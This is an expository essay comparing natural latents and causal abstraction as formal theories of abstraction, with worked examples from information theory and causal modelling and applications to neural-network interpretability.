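# Natural Latents and Causal Abstraction: Two Formal Theories of Abstraction Compared

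## Two questions about what makes a good abstraction

A litre of gas contains about 10²² molecules, but people who work with gases hardly ever track individual ones. A few numbers, such as temperature, pressure and volume, are enough to predict what the gas will do in an engine or a balloon. Temperature is an abstraction, meaning a summary that drops most of a system's detail and still supports good predictions. Most possible summaries of a system are not useful. For example, nobody has a use for the average speed of every thousandth molecule in an arbitrary list. Natural latents and causal abstraction are two mathematical theories meant to state what separates the good summaries from the rest.

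The theories start from different questions about the gas. Suppose someone measures a region of the container that is small but still holds an enormous number of molecules. What can they learn about a region on the far side? They learn almost nothing from the positions and velocities of particular molecules, because collisions quickly scramble that information. But they can estimate the temperature very precisely, and in a gas at equilibrium the far region has the same temperature. Temperature is nearly all the information the two regions share. Wentworth and Lorell, who developed the first theory as part of research on AI alignment, use this as a standard example in *Natural Latents* (2025). A natural latent is, roughly, a variable that captures just the information that separate parts of a system share.

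The other question is what happens if someone heats the gas. One way to answer it is to change the motions of all the molecules, calculate what they do next and work out the new temperature and pressure. Another is to use only the summary. In a sealed rigid container, doubling the absolute temperature doubles the pressure. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, use heating a gas to explain why the two calculations should agree. If they do, "raising the temperature increases the pressure" is a meaningful causal statement about the gas. In causal abstraction, which builds on this idea, a high-level description is good when changing the system and then summarising it gives the same result as summarising it and then changing the summary.

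Temperature does well on both questions, so the difference between them is easy to miss in the gas example. A barometer reading does well on only one, because it carries information about tomorrow's weather, but moving the needle doesn't change the weather.

The researchers also have somewhat different reasons for asking. Wentworth and Lorell want to know when two minds that make the same predictions can translate each other's concepts. The minds could be those of two people from different cultures, or of a person and an AI system. Much recent work on causal abstraction tries to establish whether a simple algorithm faithfully describes what a neural network computes.

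### Probability and information

A probability distribution gives each possible outcome a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. A fair coin has probability 1/2 of landing heads and 1/2 of landing tails. A joint distribution gives a probability to each combination of outcomes. For example, two separate fair coins have four possible combinations, each with probability 1/4.

Now suppose a bag holds two bent coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin without knowing which it is and flips it twice. Each flip on its own has an even chance of heads, but the flips are not independent. The probability of two heads is 0.41 (half of 0.81 plus half of 0.01), whereas independent flips would give 0.25. A head on the first flip raises the chance of a head on the second from 0.5 to 0.82, because the coin is then more likely to be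 the one that favours heads.

For someone who knows which coin came out of the bag, the first flip has nothing to add. The second flip of the 90% coin lands heads with probability 0.9 whatever happened before. The flips are then conditionally independent given the coin:

P(flip 1, flip 2 | coin) = P(flip 1 | coin) × P(flip 2 | coin)

The flips in this example are observables, meaning variables an agent can measure. The coin's identity is a latent variable, which the agent does not measure but uses to explain the observables.

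Extra knowledge can create dependence as well as remove it. Suppose a lamp comes on exactly when two fair coins match. The coins are independent, but someone who sees that the lamp is on can infer either coin from the other.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of X is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), summed over the possible values of X. A fair flip has an entropy of 1 bit, a flip of the 90% coin has 0.47 bits, and an outcome that is certain has none. Conditional entropy, written H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. In the bag example, the second flip has 1 bit of entropy. Knowing the first flip reduces this to 0.68 bits, and knowing which coin it is reduces it to 0.47.

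When the conditional entropy H(Y|X) is zero, Y is a function of X. When it is small, X nearly determines Y. Wentworth and Lorell give an example in which a coin's unknown bias is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a person flips the coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The median of the first batch is the side that came up more often, and its conditional entropy given the second batch is only 0.058 bits. Almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from biases within about 0.03 of one half, which make up about 6% of the possibilities and for which the median is close to a toss-up.

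The last of these tools compares two distributions over the same outcomes. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from P to Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x))

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average penalty, in bits, for predicting with Q when the outcomes follow P. It is zero only when P and Q are the same. Swapping P and Q generally changes its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

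The divergence can measure how badly independence fails. In the bag example, let P be the true joint distribution of the two flips: 0.41 for two heads, 0.41 for two tails and 0.09 for each mixed result. Let Q be the distribution if the flips were independent, 0.25 for each result. The divergence is 0.32 bits, which equals the reduction in uncertainty about the second flip from seeing the first (from 1 bit to 0.68). For someone who knows which coin it is, the divergence is zero. Wentworth and Lorell measure how closely their conditions hold in this way because real systems rarely satisfy such conditions exactly.

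### Causal models and interventions

These quantities describe what an observer can infer, but they don't determine what would happen if someone changed part of the system. For example, if two switches always match, their joint distribution is the same whichever one controls the other, but flipping the first changes the second only if the first controls the second.

A structural causal model supplies what is missing. It is a set of variables with a rule that computes each from its causes, plus some inputs whose values come from outside the model. Rubenstein and colleagues give the example of a room with a window and two light bulbs. B₁ and B₂ record whether each bulb is on, and L records whether there is light in the room. The rules are

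B₁ = E₁, B₂ = E₂, L = OR(B₁, B₂, E₃)

where E₁, E₂ and E₃ are outside influences that each take the value 0 or 1 with equal probability. One can think of E₃ as daylight. The room is dark only when all three are 0, so it is light 7/8 of the time.

An intervention sets a variable from outside. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) defines it as replacing that variable's equation with a constant and leaving every other equation unchanged. Removing the first bulb replaces B₁ = E₁ with B₁ = 0, written do(B₁ = 0). The room is then light 3/4 of the time. With both bulbs removed, it is light half of the time.

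Intervening on a variable and observing it can lead to different conclusions. A person who finds the room dark can be sure that the first bulb is off. If the person instead forces L to be 0 without changing the bulbs, the first bulb is still on half the time. In symbols, P(B₁ = 1 | L = 0) is 0, but P(B₁ = 1 | do(L = 0)) is 1/2.

A neural network already fits this definition. It consists of many simple units, each of which computes a number from the outputs of earlier units, using weights fixed by training. The numbers computed between the input and the output make up the network's hidden state. Each can serve as a variable in a causal model, with the unit's formula as its rule. Take a network with two binary inputs a and b, one hidden unit h = max(0, a + b − 1), and an output equal to h. It outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so a = 1 and b = 0 normally gives 0. If a researcher keeps those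 inputs but intervenes on the hidden state by overwriting h with 1, the output becomes 1.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) write out an entire small network as a causal model with thirteen variables. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) extends this approach to a large language model, Llama, treating both the network and the algorithm it might be using to do addition as causal models. The more detailed model in such a pair is called the low-level model, and the simpler one that a researcher proposes as its summary is called the high-level model.

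*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) points out that researchers can measure and change every low-level variable in a network exactly, which nobody can do with the weather, a brain or an economy. Researchers therefore have access to the low-level causal facts about a network from the start, but they lack a description of it that is short enough to understand.

### A three-bit adder

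As a small example, let x, y and z be independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The system outputs their sum. The proposed high-level variable is S = x + y, so the high-level model computes S and then outputs S + z.

| x | y | S = x + y | Output when z = 0 | Output when z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

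Each of the eight combinations of x, y and z has probability 1/8. S is therefore 0 with probability 1/4, 1 with probability 1/2 and 2 with probability 1/4, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. The pair (x, y) has an entropy of 2 bits. The half-bit difference arises because S doesn't specify which of x and y is 1 when exactly one of them is.

Dropping that detail doesn't affect the output, because the two middle rows of the table agree. Beckers and Halpern warn against merging variables into their sum when settings with the same total lead to different outcomes. For example, if the output were x + 2y + z instead, the middle rows would differ and S would be too coarse.

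*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduces its method with a larger version of this example, in which a network adds three whole numbers from 0 to 9. The hypothesis is that the network does the sum as a person might, adding the first two numbers, holding the result at one location in its hidden state, and then adding the third.

A network could get the same answers by adding y and z first, or x and z, or all three in one step, so the case for S has to rest on something other than the network's accuracy. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) tests alternatives of this sort on GPT-2 small, an early language model, after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10. The study compares five possible states for a layer of the network: no numbers summed yet, one of the three possible pairs summed, or all three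 summed.

### Origins of the two theories

Causal abstraction grew out of academic research on causality. The idea of grouping detailed variables into coarser ones goes back at least to work by Herbert Simon and Albert Ando in 1961, but the present line of research began in 2017, when Rubenstein and colleagues defined what it takes for two causal models at different levels of detail to be consistent. Beckers and Halpern tightened the definition a year later, Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2021, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) unifies several of the versions that have appeared since. Natural latents came out of posts on abstraction that John Wentworth wrote for the internet forum LessWrong, the first in late 2019 and most from 2020 on. His early posts were close to causal abstraction. In *What is Abstraction?* he said his short-term goal was to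 find abstractions of causal models that support questions about interventions, and in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, from 2020, he treated information as the key to prediction and causal influence as the key to planning. The conditions that he and Lorell later arrived at deal only with information. Apart from some early forum discussion of Beckers and Halpern's definitions, researchers in the two lines have seldom engaged with each other's work. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a long survey of Wentworth's programme by Chan, Lang and Jenner, relates it to machine learning, neuroscience, psychology and philosophy but has no entry for causal abstraction. Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper cites five works, none of them on causal abstraction. The closest is Judea Pearl's textbook on causality, which they cite for its graph notation.

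## Natural latents: concepts as shared information

In his early drafts Wentworth treated abstraction as transforming causal models, and one of the main transformations was composition, which merges several variables into one. By 2020 he thought composition was usually just a preparatory step. He now characterised an abstraction by the information it throws away, because most of the interesting properties come from that. For example, a program that stores an email address and a password together as one "user" has composed them without losing any information. The user starts to work as an abstraction when other parts of the program count users or pass them around without reading the email address or password.

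Wentworth then proposed that information is safe to throw away if it doesn't reach distant parts of the system. When someone types 4 + 3 into a computer, the exact voltages in the processor matter only within a few microns. Noise in the circuits wipes out all information about the voltages except the digits they encode, and what appears on the screen depends only on those digits. In symbols, f(X) is a good summary of X if P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)) for every variable Y that is far enough away. He also wrote a version for interventions in the same year.

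### Alice and Bob

Wentworth and Lorell pose the problem as one about two agents. The worry behind it, which the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous, is that two models can make exactly the same testable predictions with completely different internal structures. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same environment, and their models agree about two observables:

P(X₁, X₂ | Alice's model) = P(X₁, X₂ | Bob's model)

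The agents may disagree about everything else in the world, but they must also agree on how to divide what they see into X₁ and X₂, which is a substantial assumption.

Alice and Bob explain the same observables with latent variables A and B, which can be very different. *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, a less technical essay on the theory, gives an example in which the observables are two lists of 100 numbers. Alice models the numbers as rolls of one biased die, and Bob predicts them with a large, messy neural network. Both assign the same probabilities to every outcome, but no part of Bob's network is labeled "bias". Alice wants to know when her latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses.

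### Mediation and redundancy

The answer depends on two conditions. A latent Λ satisfies mediation if the observables are independent given Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Any information that the observables share then has to go through Λ. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's latent and Bob's latent both satisfy this condition, each within its owner's model, on the grounds that people who build such models normally want the latents to explain all the interactions between the observables. The approximate version allows an error of ε bits:

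D( P(Λ, X₁, X₂) ‖ P(Λ) P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ) ) ≤ ε

With two observables, this divergence equals the conditional mutual information I(X₁; X₂ | Λ). Mutual information measures how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For example, when someone has drawn a bent coin from the bag, one flip provides 0.32 bits of information about the next. The conditional version measures how much information X₁ and X₂ still provide about each other once Λ is known.

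Redundancy is the condition that each observable alone determines the latent, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. The approximate version is

H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of cutting a photograph of a bicycle into small patches. If every patch shows enough of the frame to reveal the bicycle's colour, the colour is redundant across the patches. A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy.

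The bag of bent coins shows that a variable can satisfy one condition without the other. The coin's identity mediates perfectly between two single flips, but it isn't redundant, because one flip leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which coin it is. If the observables are two batches of ten flips instead, either batch reduces the uncertainty to about 0.003 bits, and the coin's identity is very nearly a natural latent.

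Each condition is easy to satisfy alone. A constant is redundant across any observables, since its value is known without looking at them. X₁ itself mediates between X₁ and X₂, since X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. Mediation is easier to satisfy with a latent that contains more information, and redundancy with one that contains less, so a variable that satisfies both is fairly unusual.

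### A mediator determines every redundant variable

The central theorem is that if a latent Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and a latent Λ′ is redundant across them, then Λ determines Λ′, even if the two latents come from different models.

The exact case can be proved as follows. Once Λ is fixed at any value, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. By redundancy, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal Λ′, so they always equal each other. Two independent variables that are always equal must be constant. So Λ′ takes a single value for each value of Λ, which means that it is a function of Λ.

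With errors, the result is

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

where ε_med is the mediation error of Λ and ε_red is the larger of the two redundancy errors of Λ′. Wentworth and Lorell prove it by building up an idealised model and keeping track of its divergence from the true distribution. They start with a model in which X₁ and X₂ are exactly independent given Λ, which costs ε_med. They attach a copy of Λ′ generated from X₁ alone, which adds at most H(Λ′ | X₁), and then a second copy generated from X₂ alone, which adds at most H(Λ′ | X₂). In the finished model the two copies are independent given Λ. In reality they are the same variable, and the divergence between being identical and being independent given Λ is exactly H(Λ′ | Λ). Ignoring X₁ and X₂ at this last step can't increase the divergence, so the bound follows.

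A natural latent is the smallest mediator between its observables, in the sense that every other mediator determines it. For example, take two strings of two random bits each, where the first bits always match and the second bits are independent. The shared bit is a natural latent. Either whole string also mediates between the two, as does the shared bit together with yesterday's weather, but each of these determines the shared bit. A natural latent is also the largest redundant variable, because it mediates and therefore determines every variable that is redundant across the same observables. If two latents are both natural over the same observables, each determines the other, so they can differ only in how they label their values. In the approximate case, each has low entropy given the other.

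### When Alice can count on a translation

Suppose Alice's latent A is natural. Bob's latent B is a mediator by assumption, so the theorem applies and A is a function of B. When the conditions hold only approximately, H(A | B) is at most the mediation error of B plus twice the redundancy error of A. Alice can calculate the redundancy error of A without inspecting Bob's model.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Suppose A mediates and Alice can be sure that it is a function of any mediator Bob might choose. Bob could choose X₁ itself, which trivially mediates between itself and X₂, so A must be a function of X₁. He could also choose X₂, so A must be a function of X₂ too. A therefore satisfies redundancy as well as mediation, which makes it a natural latent.

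Both directions need the assumption that A mediates. Without it, Alice could choose a constant, which is a function of anything Bob might use but carries no information about the world. The converse also depends on how much freedom Bob has. It would be odd for him to use the raw data as his explanation of the data, and if Alice knew that he preferred compact explanations, she might be able to guarantee translation for latents that aren't natural. Wentworth and Lorell allow for this by claiming that natural latents are the only ones with a guarantee "absent further constraints".

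In the example of the die and the network, the die's bias roughly mediates between the first 100 numbers and the next 100, and Alice can estimate it reasonably well from either list. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* draws three conclusions about what a researcher might find in Bob's network. If internal activations mediate between the two lists, they must approximately encode the bias, perhaps along with other information. If the researcher can precisely estimate some activations from either list alone, the bias must approximately determine them, although they may contain less information, such as only how often the die lands on 1 or 2. Activations with both properties carry approximately the same information as the bias.

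The essay argues that this is the valuable part of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Reducing a network to a simpler circuit is conceptually easier, but it doesn't connect anything in the network to things people recognise in the world. The essay similarly argues that people value things like their friends and cool-looking trees, which are latent variables in their own models of the world, and did so long before anyone knew about quantum fields. An AI system meant to pursue what people value needs a way to find the corresponding variables in its own model.

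Wentworth and Lorell apply the same reasoning to scientific theories. If an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and its concepts are natural latents over those parts, then any later theory that makes the same predictions and explains all the interactions between the parts must contain the old concepts in some form. A physicist could in principle check whether a concept is a natural latent without knowing what the later theory will be.

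### The coin flips in numbers

To show how the errors add up, Wentworth and Lorell return to the coin with an unknown bias and its two batches of 1,000 flips. The bias is the mediator, and the mediation error is zero because the flips are independent given the bias. The redundant variable is the median of the first batch. That batch determines the median exactly, so the only error comes from guessing the median from the second batch.

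They calculate this error from the number of heads in each batch. Every bias is equally likely, so every total from 0 to 1,000 is too. Each total in the second batch gives a probability distribution over totals in the first, and so a probability that the median is heads. Averaging the entropy of the median over all possible totals gives 0.058 bits. The theorem allows for an error of this size on each side, so the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Counting the two sides separately cuts the bound to 0.058 bits, because one side contributes nothing. The true value of H(median | bias) is about 0.041 bits, so the bound is fairly tight here.

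The median is not a natural latent, though. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and most of that remains for someone who knows only which side came up more often in the first batch. A table of possible latents, all computed from the first batch, shows the trade-off:

| Latent | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | 3.9 | 0 |
| The median | 2.9 | 0.06 |
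| The share of heads, sorted into ten equal ranges | 1.0 | 0.44 |
| The exact number of heads | 0 | 6.1 |

A finer summary explains more of what the batches have in common but is harder to recover from the second batch. The ten ranges are a decent compromise, but they fall noticeably short of satisfying both conditions.

### When natural latents exist

For an exact natural latent to exist, some function of X₁ must always equal some function of X₂. Wentworth and Lorell call this a deterministic constraint between the observables. X₁ and X₂ must also be independent given the shared value of the two functions. If both conditions hold, that value is the natural latent. In a table of the joint distribution, with the values of X₁ as rows and those of X₂ as columns, the conditions require separate blocks, each labeled by a value of the natural latent, with zeros everywhere else. Within each block,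 knowing the row must give no information about the column.

Real systems rarely have this structure exactly, but Wentworth and Lorell describe three that come close:

- In a gas at equilibrium, the approximate constraint is that separate regions give almost the same estimate of the temperature. Given the temperature, well-separated regions are nearly independent.
- For 1,000 rolls of a die with an unknown bias, any 999 of the rolls give about the same estimate of the bias. The proven error bounds get worse as the number of observables grows, so Wentworth and Lorell advise treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as the other.
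- A Markov chain is a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Some chains have a part that hardly changes over a long period and a part that gets thoroughly mixed. The slow part is then an approximate natural latent between the state at the start and the state at the end.

A simple example of the third kind of chain is a ball that bounces at random inside one of two boxes and has a one-in-a-million chance of switching boxes at each step. After 1,000 steps, its position within the box gives no information about where in the box it started. But there is a 99.9% chance that the ball is in the box it started in, so someone who sees only the final position has 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the starting box.

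Very little noise can destroy an exact natural latent. *Two Classical Answers to "What Do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) considers two observables that are copies of the same random bit, except that 1% of the time an independent fair coin flip replaces the second. They still share 0.955 bits of information. But every combination of values is now possible, so the joint probability table no longer divides into blocks, and the only variables that both observers can compute with certainty are constants.

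The same essay connects the existence condition to older results in information theory. In 1973 Gács and Körner measured what two variables share by the largest variable that can be computed from either one alone. In 1975 Wyner measured it by the simplest mediator, meaning a variable that makes the two independent once its value is known. The mutual information always lies between these two measures. For a random bit and a copy that flips 10% of the time, the Gács–Körner measure is 0 bits, the mutual information is 0.53 bits and Wyner's measure is 0.87 bits. An exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal.

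How close can the approximate version get? *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) derives an identity that holds for any latent and any two observables:

I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ)

The left side sums the information each observable gives about the latent once the other is known, which is one way to measure the failure of redundancy. The last term is the mediation error, which is zero when the latent mediates perfectly. So a latent that mediates perfectly is redundant only if it contains no more information about the observables than they share with each other.

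The essay derives the full trade-off between mediation error and redundancy error for two observables with a joint normal distribution and correlation ρ. If the latent leaves a correlation of s unexplained, the smallest possible redundancy error on each side is ½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 + s)). With perfect mediation, s is zero, and this minimum approaches half a bit as ρ approaches 1. In the same limit, the best balance between the two errors leaves about 0.21 bits of each.

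The die behaves similarly. However many rolls Alice has seen, a second run of the same length halves the variance of her estimate of the bias, which gives her another half a bit of information about it. The exact bias therefore never becomes an arbitrarily good natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell call it an approximate one, which is still reasonable for long runs because the information the runs share keeps growing while the error stays the same. Two batches of 1,000 coin flips share about 3.9 bits, and two batches of a million share about 8.9.

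### Latents that the observables leave uncertain

The left side of that identity comes from an older and looser definition. Wentworth and Lorell originally required only mediation and small values of I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂). Each observable must then provide nearly all the information that the pair provides about the latent, but the pair may leave a lot unknown. They call a latent that meets these conditions a stochastic natural latent. The stricter kind, in which each observable nearly fixes the latent's value, is a deterministic natural latent, and *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) sets out its main properties.

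Suppose a mirror fogs up at about the same room temperature at which a person gets goose pimples. The temperature mediates between the mirror and the skin, and someone who has looked at the mirror learns nothing more about the temperature from the skin. Looking at both still doesn't reveal the exact temperature, so the temperature is a stochastic natural latent and not a deterministic one. A closely related latent, whether the temperature is below the point at which the mirror fogs, is deterministic.

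Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, something close to a deterministic one does too. Stochastic natural latents are easier to find in data, since a researcher can look for three variables each of which mediates between the other two, but deterministic ones give cleaner guarantees of translation. If the conjecture holds, researchers can search for stochastic latents and use the theorems about deterministic ones. The exact case is easy to prove, because any exact stochastic natural latent requires the block structure, and the block label is deterministic.

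The approximate case took much longer. Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 prize for a proof in April 2025, and that August they announced their own in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". They thought they had shown that the deterministic errors are at most nine times the stochastic ones. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) reports that the proof was wrong. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen were trying to improve the bound when they found that one step could introduce an unlimited error. They still thought the conjecture was true. In numerical searches over observables with two values each, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one, and searches with three values gave similar results.

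Lorell proved the conjecture in August 2026, after about a month of work with large language models. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and he describes the result in *Redux: Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*. There is a constant C such that, for any two observables with finitely many values, some function Γ of the observables satisfies

I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ C × [ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) ]

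for every latent Λ. Lorell's proof gives C = 1771. Readers soon reduced this to 698 and then to 96. One of them also proved a version for any number of observables, with a bound that depends on how many there are, and showed that C can't be below about 1.948.

The theorem limits only the total error. A reader used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to show that a natural stronger version, which also requires the deterministic latent to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one, is false. The counterexample uses a random bit, a noisy copy of it, and a latent that reveals the first bit some of the time and is otherwise blank. The blank cases can make this latent's redundancy error arbitrarily small, but any deterministic latent that mediates as well incurs the full error from the noise.

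A constant of 96 is too large for most practical purposes. Harwood and Gillen point out that some deterministic latents are always available. A constant latent has a total error of I(X₁; X₂), and a copy of X₁ has a total error of H(X₁ | X₂). The theorem adds something only when the stochastic error is less than about a hundredth of both errors. For the two batches of 1,000 flips, the stochastic error would have to be less than 0.04 bits, but the bell-curve formula suggests that no latent has a total error much below 0.6 bits. If the true constant is near 2, as Lorell expects from his numerical tests, the threshold rises to almost 2 bits and the theorem becomes informative about ordinary examples like this one.

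### Agents who only nearly agree

The translation theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about the observables, which real agents never do. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample showing that agents with slightly different predictions don't always have slightly different natural latents.

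Alice and Bob are considering a communication channel that takes in a million random bits and outputs a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the channel works perfectly, so that the output equals the input. Bob is almost certain that it is broken and that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. For Alice, the input is a natural latent between input and output, while for Bob, a constant is. Both latents have an error of around a billionth of a bit. The latents differ by a million bits, yet the KL divergence between Alice's and Bob's predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction.

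This is not obviously a defect in the theory. Fifty bits is small compared with a million, but it is an enormous amount of evidence, and Alice and Bob disagree about nearly everything the channel will do. Wentworth and Lorell accept that KL divergence may be the wrong measure of closeness here, but they would prefer to keep it because it fits with the tools from information theory and thermodynamics that they hope to use later.

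Wentworth and Lorell also found a partial fix for agents whose predictions agree only approximately. Each agent can construct a standard natural latent, rather than choosing any natural latent, by resampling each observable from its distribution given the others. If two agents have similar predictions, their resampled latents imply similar things about the observables, to within a bound that gets worse as the number of observables grows. Wentworth and Lorell call this bound mediocre. Wentworth has said that another version of the theory, which uses an idealised method of prediction called Solomonoff induction, does tolerate approximate agreement.

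Wentworth also concedes that the theory explains much more about which information a system needs to pass around than about how the system represents it. This is because the conditions are statements about entropy, which doesn't change when someone relabels a variable's values, however complicated the relabelling. Bob's network could store the die's bias as a single number or scramble it across thousands of units, and in both cases the bias would be a function of the network's internal state. Alice could be sure that this function existed and still have no practical way to compute it.

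## Causal abstraction: concepts as variables that can be changed

Causal abstraction is a relation between two causal models that holds when their predictions agree about what happens after someone makes a change. Mediation and redundancy, by contrast, are conditions on a single probability distribution, which describes a system that nobody is interfering with.

Two maps connect the models. The first, τ, turns each low-level state into a high-level state. For the gas, τ takes the positions and velocities of all the molecules and returns a temperature, a pressure and a volume. The second, ω, turns low-level interventions into high-level ones. For example, ω might turn one particular way of speeding up the molecules into "set the temperature to 350 kelvin".

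A researcher can then predict the effect of a low-level intervention i by two routes. One is to carry out i in the low-level model, work out the result and summarise it with τ. The other is to translate i with ω and use only the high-level model. The relation holds if the two answers match for every intervention under consideration:

τ(P_L after i) = P_H after ω(i)

P_L and P_H are probability distributions over the states of the low-level and high-level models. Applying τ to a distribution means adding up the probabilities of all low-level states with the same summary. The order of intervening and summarising must make no difference, which mathematicians call a commuting condition.

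### The condition on the three-bit adder

In the three-bit adder, τ replaces x and y with their sum S and leaves z and the output alone.

In the low-level model, the intervention do(x = 1, y = 1) makes the output 2 + z, which is 2 or 3 with equal probability, and τ then summarises the first two bits as S = 2. On the other route, ω first translates the intervention as do(S = 2). The high-level rule, S + z, then also gives an output of 2 + z, so both routes give the same result.

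Some low-level interventions have no translation. For example, do(x = 1) makes S either 1 or 2, depending on y, so it doesn't correspond to any one setting of S. The condition fails when the output is x + 2y + z, because do(x = 1, y = 0) and do(x = 0, y = 1) both translate as do(S = 1) but lead to different outputs.

### Three definitions and the faults they repair

Rubenstein and colleagues' 2017 definition, the exact transformation, adds little to the commuting condition. Each model comes with a list of allowed interventions and a probability distribution over its outside influences. Every allowed high-level intervention must be the translation of some low-level one, and ω must preserve order, so that adding changes to a low-level intervention never removes any from its translation. Otherwise, the researcher can choose the maps, lists and distributions freely.

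One example is a model in which each output is a weighted sum of many inputs, plus noise. The high-level model has only the average input and the average output. This works if every input has the same total effect on the outputs. With three inputs, two outputs and a total effect of 4 for each unit of input, the average output rises by 6 whenever the average input rises by 1, whichever inputs change. If one input had a larger total effect than the others, the average input wouldn't be enough to predict the average output.

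Beckers and Halpern argue that the definition gives the researcher too much freedom, partly because a convenient choice of distribution can hide a difference between the models. Suppose the adder's output is x + 2y + z, but y is 0 with probability 1 and the only allowed interventions are on z. The high-level rule S + z always gives the right answer, even though it would be wrong if y were 1. In their own, more extreme example, two unrelated models are exact transformations of each other because the only allowed intervention is to do nothing and each model has only one possible outcome.

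A uniform transformation has to work for every distribution over the low-level outside influences. Beckers and Halpern prove that this amounts to having a third map, τ_U, which translates the outside influences and makes the two routes agree case by case:

τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i))

Here M_L(u, i) is the state the low-level model reaches under outside influences u and intervention i. The adder with the hidden 2y fails because the case where y is 1 now counts. Strictly speaking, Beckers and Halpern's unrelated models pass, though Beckers and Halpern think they fail. The τ in that example sends every state to the same high-level state, and the uniform definition allows such a map.

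A different problem is that the freedom to choose ω allows two models with different causal structures to be uniform transformations of each other. For example, in one model of two switches, the first switch controls the second, and the allowed interventions set the first. In another model, the switches are independent, and the allowed interventions set both to the same position. If τ leaves every state unchanged and ω translates "turn the first switch on" as "turn both switches on", each model is a uniform transformation of the other.

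A high-level model can also contain structure that the low-level model lacks. Beckers and Halpern describe a high-level model with one additional variable. The model behaves normally when this variable is 1 and arbitrarily when it is 0. If τ always sets the variable to 1, the arbitrary behavior never appears in the comparison between the two models.

Their next definition, τ-abstraction, fixes both faults. It requires τ to be surjective, meaning that every high-level state is the summary of at least one low-level state. This excludes the additional variable and the map that sends every state to the same high-level state. The map τ also determines ω, so the researcher no longer chooses it. An intervention fixes some variables and leaves the rest free. Translating a low-level intervention means applying τ to every low-level state compatible with it. If the resulting high-level states are exactly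 those compatible with some high-level intervention, that intervention is the translation; otherwise there is none. In the adder, the summaries of the states with x = 1 and y = 1 all have S = 2 and together include every combination of z and the output, so do(x = 1, y = 1) translates to do(S = 2). With the two switches, τ maps each state to itself, so "turn the first switch on" can only translate as itself.

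### Strong and constructive abstraction

A τ-abstraction still comes with a list of allowed interventions, and a researcher could leave out the awkward ones. A strong abstraction removes that choice. Every high-level intervention must be the translation of some low-level one, and the two routes must agree for every low-level intervention that has a translation.

Requiring a high-level model to match every low-level intervention is often too strict. Beckers and Halpern give the example of an object with mass m, velocity v and height h, which a high-level model describes by its kinetic energy ½mv² and potential energy 9.81mh. Suppose someone sets the mass to 2 kilograms. Velocity and height are still free, so every combination of the two energies remains possible, and the intervention translates to no intervention in the high-level model. But if the mass was 1 kilogram before, both energies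 have doubled. The high-level model is still a sensible τ-abstraction if the allowed interventions always set mass, velocity and height together.

Another example is a grid of 100 × 100 black and white pixels. The high-level variables are the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. Because the halves share a quadrant, the two counts can't differ by more than 2,500, so a high-level intervention that sets them further apart has no low-level counterpart. Replacing the two counts with a single count for the whole grid gives a strong abstraction.

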